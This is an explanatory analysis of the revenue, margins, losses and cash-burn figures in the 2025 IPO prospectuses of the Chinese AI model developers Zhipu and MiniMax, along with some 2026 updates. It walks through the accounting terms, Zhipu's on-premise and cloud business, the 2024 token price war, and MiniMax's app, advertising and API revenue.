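# Revenue and losses in the Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectuses, and how they changed in 2026

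## The two companies, their listing documents and the accounting terms

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers of large AI models, systems that learn from large amounts of text, images or sound and can then write, program, hold a conversation or produce video. Both companies listed their shares on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. To list, each had to publish a prospectus with audited accounts, and these were the first from Chinese companies built around large models. China's technology giants also develop models, but only as a small part of their business, so their accounts show little about what a model earns or costs.

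Both companies' losses are far larger than their revenue. A widely repeated claim is that they lose more than $10 for every $1 of revenue. Whether that is right depends on the period and on which of several measures of loss is used, so this section explains the listing documents and accounting terms before the figures.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, including Tang Jie, founded Zhipu in 2019, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). Its legal name in English is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it now trades as Z.AI. Its models belong to the GLM family, and anyone may download several of them. Its revenue comes mainly from organisations. The broker KGI's *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026) describes a company focused on enterprises, and Zhipu itself counted more than 8,000 institutional customers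 by June 2025, including public bodies as well as firms. It had raised over 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds of private funding. Zhipu began preparing to list in Shanghai in April 2025 but turned to Hong Kong after the mainland regulator did not respond to the plan, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).

MiniMax is based in Shanghai and began work in January 2022, although its parent company had existed in the Cayman Islands since June 2021. Its founder, Yan Junjie, had been a vice president of the AI company SenseTime, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). MiniMax builds text, speech, music and video models and uses them in its own apps. According to MiniMax, it released Talkie, in which users chat with virtual characters, in June 2023, Talkie's Chinese counterpart Xingye in September 2023, and the video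 generator Hailuo AI in August 2024. Other companies can build the same models into their own software through MiniMax's Open Platform. Investors valued the company at $200 million in its first funding round, in December 2021, and at $4.24 billion in August 2025. This rise had a large effect on its reported losses.

### The documents and the periods they cover

An applicant for a Hong Kong listing must first pass a hearing at the exchange. Zhipu passed on 16 December 2025 and MiniMax on 17 December, according to *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings* (Zhang, 2025). A successful applicant then publishes a near-final draft of its prospectus, called the hearing document. The exchange and the securities regulator require this solely to inform the public, according to the standard warning in another applicant's hearing document, JF Wealth Holdings' *Post Hearing Information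 Pack*. Zhipu's hearing document is dated 19 December. *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (Liu, 2025) reports that MiniMax's came out on 21 December.

These drafts contain almost all of the accounts, but the companies had to black out anything that bears on the offer, including the share price, the expected proceeds, the cost of listing and how many months each company thought its money would last.

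The full prospectuses followed within days. Zhipu's is dated 30 December, the day its offer opened according to uSMART's *AI Large-Model Developer Knowledge Atlas Launches Hong Kong Listing*, and MiniMax's is dated 31 December. Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January 2026. MiniMax's began trading on 9 January, a date confirmed in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Both sets of accounts cover the calendar years 2022, 2023 and 2024. Zhipu's also cover the first six months of 2025, and MiniMax's the first nine. Zhipu reports in yuan and MiniMax in US dollars, which doesn't affect ratios such as loss per unit of revenue because the currency cancels out. However, the extra quarter in MiniMax's accounts can shift these ratios, because revenue at both companies was changing quickly.

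### Chapter 18C

A company can ordinarily list on Hong Kong's main board only if it passes one of three financial tests, based on past profits or some combination of revenue, cash flow and market value. Zhipu and MiniMax each stated that they could not pass any of these tests and applied instead under Chapter 18C of the listing rules, a route for "specialist technology companies" in approved fields, including AI.

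Chapter 18C classes companies above a set revenue threshold as Commercial Companies and those below it as Pre-Commercial Companies. MiniMax listed as a Pre-Commercial Company and had to warn on the cover of its hearing document that such companies face "a higher risk of corporate failure" if they cannot raise enough outside money or sell enough to keep going. The exchange also puts a "P" beside the stock's name, and the founders and certain early investors may not sell until at least 30 days after the exchange announces the removal of the Pre-Commercial label.

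MiniMax expected its 2025 revenue to meet the threshold, and it evidently did. *MiniMax Group Inc*, on the filings index FinancialReports, lists an April 2026 notice in which MiniMax announced that the exchange had approved it as a Commercial Company and removed the marker. The approval is little evidence of profitability, because the threshold is based on revenue and a company can meet it while its losses grow.

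### Three ways to sell a model

A developer can install its model on a customer's own computers. Zhipu calls this on-premise deployment, and the buyer is typically an organisation that wants to keep sensitive data in-house or to adapt the model to a specialised task. Zhipu books the revenue at a single moment, when it has delivered the model and the customer has accepted it. MiniMax follows the same rule for the models it licenses to enterprises, a business that it reports together with its Open Platform. The direct costs are largely those of a project: wages for the people who install and maintain the system, a provision for warranty claims, and fees to contractors. Once the model is running on the customer's machines, heavier use costs the developer little. (Computing is not entirely free to Zhipu here. Its computing fees in the first half of 2025 exceeded the whole cost of its cloud business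 by 6.6 million yuan, so at least that much must belong to installations.)

Booking all of a project's revenue when the customer accepts it makes revenue uneven from one period to the next. A project accepted on 1 July adds nothing to first-half revenue, however much work was done before then. Zhipu booked only about a tenth of its 2024 installation revenue in the first half of that year. Growth alone cannot explain this, because installation revenue was lower in the first half of 2025 than in the second half of 2024. A first-half loss ratio may therefore look worse than the full-year ratio.

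Alternatively, the developer can keep the model on cloud servers and charge for access. The customer, usually a business or a programmer, connects its software through an API, an interface that carries requests to the model and returns its answers. Usage is measured in tokens, the small units of text or other data that the model handles. MiniMax books API revenue as customers make their calls and bills them at the end of each month for the tokens they have used. Zhipu's cloud-based deployment includes both usage-based contracts, which it books according to use, and subscriptions, which it books evenly over the contract term. Unlike with an installation, the developer must pay for computing power each time it runs the model to answer a request, a process known as inference. Revenue and cost therefore rise together, and the margin depends on the difference between the price of a token and the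 cost of producing it.

The remaining option is to build an app. Here the payers are individual users and advertisers, and MiniMax needs several rules to decide when it has earned their money:

- It collects subscriptions in advance and books them evenly over the membership period.
- Users also buy credits to spend on virtual items. MiniMax books an item that the user consumes at once when that happens, and spreads a lasting item over the time for which it estimates that paying users stay active.
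- It books advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on the advert.

An app's inference costs rise with every message or video, including those from free users. MiniMax also pays commissions to the outside platforms that distribute its apps, and it counts these as a direct cost. It records advertising to attract users separately, under selling expenses.

### From revenue to net loss

The various measures of loss are easiest to understand through an invented example. Suppose a company called Lantern sells API access and an app, and has the following results for one year.

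| Lantern's accounts | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Direct cost of supply (inference, commissions) | −60 |
| **Gross profit** | **40** |
| Research and development | −250 |
| Selling and marketing | −50 |
| Administration | −40 |
| **Operating loss** | **−300** |
| Charge on investors' pre-IPO shares | −200 |
| **Net loss** | **−500** |
| Add back: charge on investors' pre-IPO shares | 200 |
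| Add back: share-based pay | 20 |
| Add back: listing costs | 10 |
| **Adjusted net loss** | **−270** |

Lantern's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supply, is 40%. This figure excludes the cost of developing the model. MiniMax counts the computing power used to answer customers' requests as a cost of sales, and the computing power used to train new models as research and development. A developer can therefore earn a decent margin on every request while spending several times its revenue on training alone.

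The operating loss includes research, selling and administrative expenses. Zhipu reports this figure in its accounts, but MiniMax's income statement goes from gross profit to the loss before tax without an operating subtotal, so anyone comparing the two companies' operating losses has to calculate MiniMax's.

Most of the confusion comes from the shares that investors in a start-up hold before it lists. These shares usually carry special rights, including the right to demand their money back in certain events. Because the company might have to pay, such shares count as a debt under international accounting standards. MiniMax revalues this debt at each reporting date at its fair value, which is roughly what the shares would sell for.

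Suppose Lantern's investors hold a fifth of the company. At the start of the year Lantern is worth $2 billion, and it records their stake as a debt of $400 million. By the end of the year Lantern is worth $3 billion, so the debt has grown to $600 million. Lantern records the $200 million increase as a loss, although no money has left the company. Its reported loss is bigger because its valuation rose. If the valuation had fallen, Lantern would have recorded a gain.

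When a company lists, the investors' special rights end, their shares become ordinary shares and the debt becomes equity. This also improves the balance sheet. At the end of September 2025, MiniMax's liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.3 billion, but $2.3 billion of those liabilities were investors' shares. Without them, it would have had net assets of about $1 billion.

The effect on the reported loss can be large. MiniMax's *2025年度報告* (2026), the Chinese edition of its annual report, gives a net loss of $1,871.6 million for 2025 and an adjusted net loss of $250.9 million.

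Zhipu's accounts contain a similar charge, but the company calculates it from the present value of the investors' instruments, which is the amount it might have to repay, discounted for the time until payment. The charge therefore behaves more like interest building up on a loan than like a loss that moves with the share price. It made up about 18% of Zhipu's net loss in the first half of 2025, while MiniMax's charge made up 61% of its net loss in the first nine months. The difference between the two companies' net losses is therefore partly due to their accounting methods.

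Adjusted net loss removes most of that difference. Both companies start from net loss and add back the charge on investors' shares, share-based pay (the cost of shares and options given to staff) and listing expenses. The listing expenses are blacked out in the hearing documents, but they can be calculated from the other figures as 17.7 million yuan for Zhipu in the first half of 2025 and $3.7 million for MiniMax in the nine months to September.

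The adjusted loss is the better guide to how the business is doing, but accounting standards do not define it, and each company warns that other firms may calculate theirs differently. It excludes share-based pay, which uses no cash but dilutes existing shareholders, who might reasonably regard it as a cost. It still includes income from money in the bank. Interest, investment gains and other income reduced MiniMax's adjusted loss by $31.2 million in the first nine months of 2025.

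### Two definitions of cash burn

Each of these losses differs from the cash a company spends. Of Lantern's $500 million net loss, the $200 million charge and the $20 million of share-based pay involved no cash, which leaves $280 million. Suppose Lantern also put off paying $50 million of suppliers' bills until the next year and collected $10 million in subscription fees it had not yet earned. Its operations then used $220 million in cash. It spent another $15 million on equipment and $5 million on leases, for a total of $240 million, or $20 million a month.

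That total is what MiniMax calls cash burn, the sum of net cash used in operations, capital expenditure and lease payments. Zhipu adds a fourth part, the net amount spent on wealth management products, which are investments that companies buy to earn a return on idle cash. Zhipu also states the result as a monthly average, whereas MiniMax gives a total for the period. If Lantern moved $120 million from its bank account into wealth management products, its burn would stay at $20 million a month by MiniMax's definition but rise to $30 million by Zhipu's. In a year when Lantern sold more of these products than it bought, Zhipu's definition would give the lower figure.

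Counting the purchase of an investment that can soon be turned back into cash as cash burn seems hard to justify, and it distorts estimates of how long a company's money will last. That estimate is the available funds divided by the monthly burn. Zhipu includes short-term investments in its available funds. If these are the same wealth management products whose purchase it counts as burn, as seems likely, buying them raises the burn without reducing the funds. If Lantern held $720 million in cash and such products at the end of the year, its money would last 36 months by MiniMax's definition and 24 by Zhipu's. Both companies also include undrawn bank credit in their available funds, though they would have to borrow and repay it. For MiniMax this was a minor item, $39.4 million of $1,046.2 million at the end of September 2025. Zhipu includes it in a single total of 8.94 billion yuan at the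 end of October.

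## Zhipu's revenue from 2022 to mid-2025: models installed on customers' servers

Zhipu earned most of its early revenue by installing models on its customers' own servers. This on-premise deployment brought in 95.5% of revenue in 2022 and 84.8% in the first half of 2025. Total revenue in those six months was higher than in all of 2023. Cloud-based deployment supplied the rest of the revenue in each period, but by 2025 cloud revenue no longer covered its direct costs.

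| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue (million yuan) | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 190.9 |
| On-premise revenue (million yuan) | 54.8 | 112.6 | 263.9 | 161.8 |
| Cloud revenue (million yuan) | 2.6 | 11.9 | 48.5 | 29.1 |
| On-premise share of revenue | 95.5% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| On-premise gross margin | 53.6% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Cloud gross margin | 76.1% | 31.0% | 3.4% | −0.4% |

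These sums are modest, but the market was also small. Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy that Zhipu engaged to describe its industry, put the Chinese market for large language models at 5.3 billion yuan in 2024 and ranked Zhipu second among suppliers, with a 6.6% share. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a newsletter article on the two prospectuses, identifies the leader as iFlytek, a partly state-owned company with 9.4%, and places Alibaba, SenseTime and Baidu behind Zhipu. The percentages seem to exclude spending by individuals, since Zhipu's 312.4 million yuan is 6.6% of the 4.7 billion yuan that institutions spent, but only 5.9% of the whole market.

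### What an installation involves

Zhipu sells each installation as a package. The price depends on the type and size of the models, the computing capacity included and the cost of setup. Customers pay either once or annually.

Zhipu first discusses with the customer which tasks the model should perform, how much data the customer has, how good it is, and what the law allows. Zhipu's staff then adapt one of its existing models. They may fine-tune it (train it briefly on examples of the task) or train it further on a larger body of the customer's own material. They often also write standing instructions to steer its answers. After delivery, they keep adjusting the system in response to the customer's comments.

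Kingsoft Office, which makes the WPS office software, is one of the customers Zhipu describes. Kingsoft had been building a separate small model for each AI function, and these models were slow to develop and expensive to maintain. Zhipu connected its large models to Kingsoft's products instead, so a user can supply a topic and have the software draft an outline, slides and an accompanying speech. Another customer, a maker of high-end electric cars, had a voice assistant that recognized only exact commands. Zhipu's replacement asks follow-up questions until it has established what the driver wants.

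In both cases Zhipu had already developed the underlying model and could sell it to other customers, but each adaptation was specific to one customer.

### Software licence or project work

A software company can issue another copy of a finished program at almost no cost, so a licence business should become more profitable with each sale. A company that does projects has to pay people to do each one.

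Zhipu's customer numbers allow a rough test, although its installations surely varied a great deal in size.

| On-premise deployment | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Institutional customers | 48 | 61 | 123 | 95 |
| Revenue per customer (million yuan) | 1.14 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| Direct cost per customer (million yuan) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

In 2023 the installation business behaved much like a licence business. Revenue doubled while direct costs rose by only 41%, and the margin climbed from 53.6% to 68.2%. In 2024 Zhipu doubled its number of customers and its installation revenue grew 2.3-fold, but its direct costs grew 2.5-fold. Serving a typical customer cost about as much in early 2025 as in 2024, and more than in 2022.

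The margin then fell to 59.1% in the first half of 2025. Payroll was the largest direct cost, at 39.4% of the total, but it was shrinking relative to revenue, so it probably didn't cause the fall. Zhipu breaks its costs down by type only for the company as a whole, so the cost figures here include the cloud business.

| Direct costs as a share of total revenue | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
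| Payroll | 23.8% | 19.7% |
| Computing fees | 9.7% | 18.8% |
| Warranty provision | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Outsourced technical work | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Taxes and other | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| **Total** | **43.7%** | **50.0%** |

The share spent on computing nearly doubled, although the cloud business made up no more of revenue than before. At least 6.6 million yuan of computing fees in early 2025 belonged to installations. That is 4.1% of installation revenue, while the installation margin fell by 6.9 percentage points. The true amount is probably higher, because the cloud business must have had some staff costs too. Packages that include computing capacity are a plausible explanation. Part of the fall in the margin may also be seasonal, since it was 62.6% in the first half of 2024 and 66.4% in the second.

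Judging by the accounts, installation was between selling a software licence and doing project work. A margin near 60% is hard to earn from labour alone, so customers were evidently paying for a model that Zhipu had already built. But each new customer added substantial costs for wages, computing and warranty repairs, with no visible economies of scale after 2023. The margin excludes research spending, which was more than eight times Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025.

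### The effect of booking revenue on acceptance

Zhipu's revenue was very uneven in 2024 because of when customers accepted its work. The first half brought in 44.9 million yuan, 14% of the year's total. Customers may have timed their acceptances to fit annual budgets, which would be plausible because many of them are public bodies, but one year isn't enough to show a pattern.

| | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2025 |
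|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On-premise revenue (million yuan) | 26.8 | 237.1 | 161.8 |
| Cloud revenue (million yuan) | 18.1 | 30.4 | 29.1 |
| Total revenue (million yuan) | 44.9 | 267.5 | 190.9 |
| Cloud share of revenue | 40.3% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| Cloud gross margin | 28.6% | −11.7% | −0.4% |

Zhipu's apparent growth rate therefore depends on which periods are compared. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was 325% higher than a year earlier but 29% lower than in the preceding six months. In the year to June 2025, revenue was 458.4 million yuan, 47% more than in calendar 2024. Zhipu estimated that revenue in the third quarter of 2025 grew by over 60% from a year earlier.

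Timing also distorts the mix of revenue. Cloud sales made up 40.3% of the total in early 2024 because customers accepted very few installations in those months, not because Zhipu was already moving away from installations. The large shift came later. By the first half of 2026, Zhipu's total revenue had reached 953.9 million yuan, as Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters.

### The cloud margin and the price war of 2024

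The cloud margin fell from 76.1% in 2022 to slightly below zero in early 2025. The first and largest drop came in 2023, before a price war broke out among Chinese developers in 2024, so the price war does not explain the whole decline. The 2022 margin is a poor guide to what a sizeable cloud business would earn, because Zhipu sold only 2.6 million yuan of cloud services that year and recorded no computing fees among its direct costs. In 2023 it recorded 12.0 million yuan of computing fees, and the cloud margin fell to 31.0%.

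The price war began in May 2024. On 6 May DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens (the text a customer sends to the model) and 2 yuan per million output tokens. On 11 May Zhipu cut the price of GLM-3-Turbo, its entry-level model, from 5 yuan per million tokens to 1 yuan. On 15 May ByteDance announced a price of 0.8 yuan per million input tokens for its main Doubao model. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two of its lighter models free. Tencent made a light model free the next day, and Zhipu did the same with GLM-4-Flash in August.

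The announced price cuts ranged from 80% for GLM-3-Turbo to 97.5% for Qwen-Long, and some models became free. The cuts applied to particular models, many of them among the cheaper ones in a developer's range, so these percentages don't measure how much the average price customers paid fell.

Zhipu's half-year figures fit the timing of the price war. The first half of 2024 included only the first few weeks of the price war, and the cloud margin was 28.6%, close to the 2023 level. In the second half, Zhipu lost 11.7 yuan on every 100 yuan of cloud sales before paying for research or marketing, which brought the full-year margin down to 3.4%.

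Company-wide computing fees rose at the same time, from 8.5 million yuan in the first half to 21.7 million in the second. The cloud margin fell because Zhipu's direct cloud costs grew by 163% between the two halves, while its cloud revenue grew by only 68%.

If the cost of serving a given amount of use had stayed the same, use would also have grown by 163%, and revenue per unit of use would have fallen by about 36%. Zhipu's models were probably becoming cheaper to run, in which case its average price must have fallen further. But if Zhipu had cut prices by 80% across all its cloud sales with no change in the cost of supply, it would have spent more than three yuan for every yuan of revenue. It actually spent 1.12 yuan, so either its costs also fell steeply or much of its revenue came from subscriptions and more expensive models that the cuts didn't affect. The accounts don't list prices and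 volumes separately, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

Zhipu's direct cloud costs in 2024 exceeded its total computing costs by 16.7 million yuan, so at least 36% of those cloud costs must have gone on things other than computing, presumably in large part staff.

By the first half of 2025 the margin had recovered to −0.4%, but cloud revenue was 4% lower than in the previous six months. Zhipu reported that use of its models rose from an average of 0.2 trillion tokens a day in December 2024 to 4.6 trillion in June 2025. Even at half a yuan per million tokens, June's volume would have been worth about 69 million yuan, more than twice the cloud revenue of the whole half-year, so most of those tokens must have earned Zhipu little or nothing. Individuals could generally use its websites and apps for free, and its international site, Z.ai, had produced no revenue by then. Zhipu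 may have counted much of the cost of this free use outside the cloud business's direct costs, in which case the −0.4% margin makes the service look closer to breaking even than it was.

### Who bought

Most of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 came from a few large customers, so its total of more than 8,000 institutional customers by June is misleading. It served 3,156 institutions in those six months, of which 3,061 used the cloud and the other 95 had models installed on their own servers. Cloud customers brought in an average of at most about 9,500 yuan each. The true average is lower because cloud revenue also includes individuals' subscriptions. Installation customers brought in an average of about 180 times the 9,500 yuan figure.

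Zhipu relied heavily on a few customers, though less over time. Its five largest supplied 61.5% of revenue in 2023, 45.5% in 2024 and 40.0% in the first half of 2025. The largest accounted for 19.0% of revenue in 2024, or about 59 million yuan, and 11.0% in the first half of 2025.

Many of the buyers were state-owned companies or public bodies. ChinaTalk reports that 13.6% of installation revenue in 2025 came from telecoms, a sector dominated by state-owned firms in China, and a further 29.4% from other public-sector clients. ChinaTalk dates these shares to the first nine months of the year, but its overseas sales figure for the same period matches Zhipu's accounts for the six months to June, so the shares probably cover the half-year too. Together they come to about 70 million yuan, or 36% of Zhipu's total revenue in that half, excluding any cloud sales to public bodies.

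ChinaTalk also infers that Zhipu's second-largest customer in 2025 was "almost certainly" the Ningxia branch of China Telecom, based on Zhipu's description of an unnamed telecoms operator with a registered capital of 213.1 billion yuan and listings in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The quoted details are good evidence of a national carrier, but they do not identify the Ningxia branch. The largest customer was an unnamed IT company, and ChinaTalk connects that company's work with Zhipu to online art lessons, live-stream shopping and educational services.

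Zhipu says its public-sector work includes models that monitor bus flow and estimate arrival times for a city's public transport managers, and a system that checks images of roads and bridges for structural hazards. Besides Kingsoft, its named clients include the recruitment site Zhaopin.com, the dairy company Mengniu, the character-creation platform Nieta and the academic database AMiner. Mengniu used a Zhipu model for an "AI nutritionist" that answers questions about healthy eating. AMiner is not a typical outside customer, because Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, helped to develop it.

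Zhipu made its first installation sales in Southeast Asia in 2024, worth 1.1 million yuan. In the first half of 2025, customers in Malaysia and Singapore paid 17.9 million yuan, or 11.1% of installation revenue, and customers in the United States paid 0.9 million. ChinaTalk links the Southeast Asian business to Zhipu's work on national and municipal model platforms in the region. Most of the growth in installation revenue came from mainland China, where it rose more than fivefold, from 26.8 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 143.0 million in the first half of 2025.

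### How much of the revenue had customers paid?

Zhipu books a sale when the customer accepts the work, which can be before the customer pays. In 2024 its trade and other receivables, the amounts others owe it, rose by 415.0 million yuan, more than its revenue of 312.4 million yuan that year. In 2023 they rose by 269.5 million yuan, also more than the year's revenue.

"Other receivables" can include much besides customers' bills, such as deposits, tax the company expects to reclaim and, in many companies' accounts, advance payments to suppliers. Zhipu was buying computing services worth far more than its sales, so these items could easily be substantial, and the figures alone don't show that customers weren't paying.

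Revenue sets a rough limit on how much of the increase customers could account for. Their bills also include value-added tax, which is at most 13% in China, so Zhipu would have billed at most about 353 million yuan for its 2024 sales. Even if customers had paid none of that by the end of the year, about 62 million yuan of the increase would have had to come from elsewhere. By the same calculation, at least 145 million yuan of the total increase of 704 million over 2022 to 2024 would have had to come from elsewhere. The limit would be too low if Zhipu billed customers well before booking the revenue, or if it resold equipment and booked only its commission while the customer owed the full price.

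The total of unpaid bills could have been well below the limit, but it was probably still large, since customers accepted most of the year's installations in the second half and some would have had little time to pay by 31 December. Between the start of 2023 and June 2025, Zhipu also recorded losses of 47.7 million yuan on financial assets that had fallen in value. Such losses normally come largely from debts a company doubts it will collect. If all of them related to customers, Zhipu was setting aside almost 8% of its revenue for bills it might not collect.

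The increase in what others owed Zhipu did not drain its cash in 2024, because Zhipu was also slow to pay its own bills. Its trade and other payables, the amounts it owed to suppliers and others, rose by 416.0 million yuan, almost exactly offsetting the increase.

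## MiniMax's revenue from 2023 to September 2025: consumer apps, advertising and an API

MiniMax earned most of its revenue from apps for individuals, whereas Zhipu sold mainly to institutions. MiniMax reports revenue of $3.5 million in 2023, $30.5 million in 2024 and $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. In those nine months, the character-chat apps Talkie and Xingye brought in 35.1% of revenue, the video generator Hailuo AI 32.6%, and two smaller apps 3.4%. The other 28.9% came from the Open Platform and related services for enterprises. This business earned about 86% of gross profit.

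| Revenue ($ million) | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Talkie/Xingye, advertising | 0 | 14.6 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Talkie/Xingye, users' payments | 0.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Hailuo AI | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Two smaller apps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 2.7 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 15.4 |
| **Total** | **3.5** | **30.5** | **19.5** | **53.4** |
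| Apps' share of revenue | 21.9% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 71.1% |

Enterprise customers supplied 78.1% of MiniMax's revenue in 2023. The company signed its first API customer in May that year, a month before it released Talkie. Talkie and Xingye then accounted for more than two thirds of revenue growth in 2024. Hailuo AI accounted for just over half of the increase between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025.

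MiniMax also had much less trouble than Zhipu collecting payment, because app users pay in advance. Its customers owed it $8.1 million at the end of September 2025, according to MiniMax's *Accountants’ Report on Historical Financial Information*, and it had written off only $22,000 for doubtful debts in the previous nine months.

### What the products do

Talkie's virtual characters can refer back to earlier conversations. A manager quoted in KrASIA's *Talkie’s global traction puts MiniMax in AI’s top tier but risks loom* describes a character that asked a user whether they had fulfilled their dream of going to Iceland. Most people use the app for free and see adverts.

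Hailuo AI makes images and short videos from text or a picture, and MiniMax aims it at people who make online content or advertising. Subscriptions supplied 81% of Hailuo AI's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and credits supplied the rest. Of the two smaller apps, MiniMax is an agent that writes code, does research and drafts documents, and MiniMax Audio turns text into speech.

MiniMax reports revenue from its API business, the Open Platform, together with revenue from two other enterprise services: computing capacity reserved for a single customer, and licences to run a model on the customer's own systems. It doesn't break down the total, so the API's revenue is unknown.

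### Users' payments and advertisers' payments

MiniMax's apps earned $38.0 million in the first nine months of 2025, or 71.1% of its revenue, but users paid only $26.8 million of that, about half of the company's total revenue. The other $11.2 million, about a fifth of the total, came from advertising on Talkie and Xingye.

In 2024, by contrast, advertising supplied 47.8% of revenue, twice as much as users paid. It let MiniMax earn money from millions of people who would never have subscribed. The company sells at least part of its advertising space through a mediation platform, which finds advertisers to fill it.

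Average monthly users of Talkie and Xingye rose by 62% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, but advertising revenue rose by only 13%. Nine-month advertising revenue per monthly user fell from about 80 cents to 56 cents.

Advertising revenue fell from $4.7 million in the last quarter of 2024 to an average of $3.7 million a quarter afterwards. Some of the fall is probably seasonal, since advertisers tend to spend most before Christmas. Apple's removal of Talkie from its App Store in some countries, from mid-December 2024 to mid-February 2025, probably contributed too. Users' payments on Talkie and Xingye meanwhile doubled, from $1.2 million to an average of $2.5 million a quarter.

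### A large audience and a paying one

Talkie and Xingye had far more users than Hailuo AI, but Hailuo's users paid much more.

| January to September 2025 | Talkie/Xingye | Hailuo AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average monthly users | 20.1 million | 5.6 million |
| New users | 51.0 million | 36.6 million |
| Paying users | 1.39 million | 311,000 |
| Average spending per paying user | $5 | $56 |
| Revenue per average monthly user, including advertising | $0.94 | $3.09 |

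The spending figures cover all nine months. A paying user is anyone who paid at least once in that time, so the $56 spent on Hailuo could be a single large purchase or several months of a cheap subscription.

At most about 2.7% of Talkie and Xingye users paid during the nine months. That figure divides paying users by the 51.0 million new users the apps gained, and it is an upper limit because people who had joined earlier were using the apps too. The limit for Hailuo is about 0.8%. Both are rough, since MiniMax counts devices and accounts and one person may have several. Dividing paying users by monthly users gives 7% for Talkie, but this overstates the share because the number of payers builds up over nine months while the number of users is an average for one month.

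KrASIA reports a much higher figure from the same manager, saying that 80% of people who use Talkie for a week go on to pay. This is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, because 1.39 million payers would then imply that only about 1.7 million people had used the app for a week, out of 20 million monthly users.

The number of people paying on Talkie and Xingye nearly tripled between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, but their average spending fell from $7 to $5. Hailuo had far fewer customers but earned almost as much as Talkie and Xingye did from users and advertisers combined. People who make videos for work have an obvious reason to pay $56 for Hailuo, although MiniMax doesn't say how many of its customers are professionals.

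### Why the gross margin rose

MiniMax's gross margin rose from −24.7% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2024 and 23.3% in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax attributes the rise mainly to more capable models and more efficient inference. The figures for each business suggest that charging for the apps mattered at least as much.

| Gross margin | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
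| Apps | −380.2% | −8.1% | −23.5% | 4.7% |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 75.1% | 63.2% | 62.3% | 69.4% |
| **Whole company** | **−24.7%** | **12.2%** | **2.6%** | **23.3%** |

In 2023 MiniMax spent $3.6 million on providing its apps and earned less than $0.8 million from them. In 2024 it spent $23.6 million, but by then it was also selling advertising, which brought in $14.6 million. This made the company's gross margin positive that year. Without advertising, and with the same costs, the company would have had a gross loss of $10.9 million instead of a gross profit of $3.7 million, and the apps would have lost $16.4 million before any research or marketing.

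The next improvement, from 2.6% to 23.3% between the two nine-month periods, also came almost entirely from the apps. Dividing the apps' revenue and direct costs by their average monthly users is one way to test the efficiency explanation. Revenue per user rose by 49%, from $0.93 to $1.38. Direct cost per user rose by 15%, from $1.14 to $1.31, instead of falling.

This doesn't refute MiniMax's explanation. Making a video takes far more computing than answering a chat message, and Hailuo had hardly any users in the first nine months of 2024, so the cost of each message and each video may well have fallen even as the average cost of serving a user rose. But the apps stopped losing money because users and advertisers paid more per user, and in 2025 most of the extra money came from Hailuo's subscribers.

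The improvement was not steady. Subtracting the first nine months of 2024 from the full year gives a gross margin of 29.2% for the last quarter of 2024, higher than the 23.3% for the first nine months of 2025. The apps' gross margin fell from 17.0% to 4.7% between the same periods. One quarter is a short period, and the nine-month figures for 2024 are unaudited. But MiniMax's comparison with the same months of the previous year does not show that the apps' costs grew faster than their revenue after the last quarter of 2024.

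App-store commissions are a small part of those costs. MiniMax paid $2.4 million in commissions to distribution platforms in the first nine months of 2025, or about 9% of what users spent. Apple and Google usually keep 15% to 30% of in-app payments, so many customers probably paid on the web, where Hailuo is also available.

### The Open Platform's 69.4% margin

Press reports on the listing often repeated a gross margin of 69.4% for the Open Platform and enterprise services, which matches the accounts. In the first nine months of 2025, these services earned $15.4 million and had direct costs of $4.7 million, leaving a gross profit of $10.7 million. The apps earned $38.0 million and had direct costs of $36.2 million, leaving $1.8 million. The Open Platform and enterprise services therefore produced 29% of the company's revenue and 86% of its $12.5 million gross profit.

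The API should have a better margin than the apps because developers pay for the tokens they use, whereas MiniMax has to serve tens of millions of app users who pay nothing. Licences raise the margin further because the customer pays for the computing.

Even so, MiniMax's margin contrasts sharply with that of Zhipu's cloud business, which was −0.4% in the first half of 2025. But MiniMax's figure includes licences, which Zhipu counts as on-premise deployment. MiniMax also sells speech and video models, whereas the Chinese price war of 2024 was about text. MiniMax counted only $0.6 million of wages as a direct cost across the whole company, while Zhipu's cloud business seems to have had substantial staff costs. It is hard to say how much of the gap would remain if both companies sold the same things and counted revenue and costs the same way.

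The 69.4% also depends on how MiniMax divides its computing bill. Inference cost $38.0 million in the nine months, or 92.7% of all direct costs. MiniMax describes a system that moves computing capacity between tasks as demand changes and uses a common framework for training and inference. When several products share servers, the company has to decide how much of the bill to assign to each.

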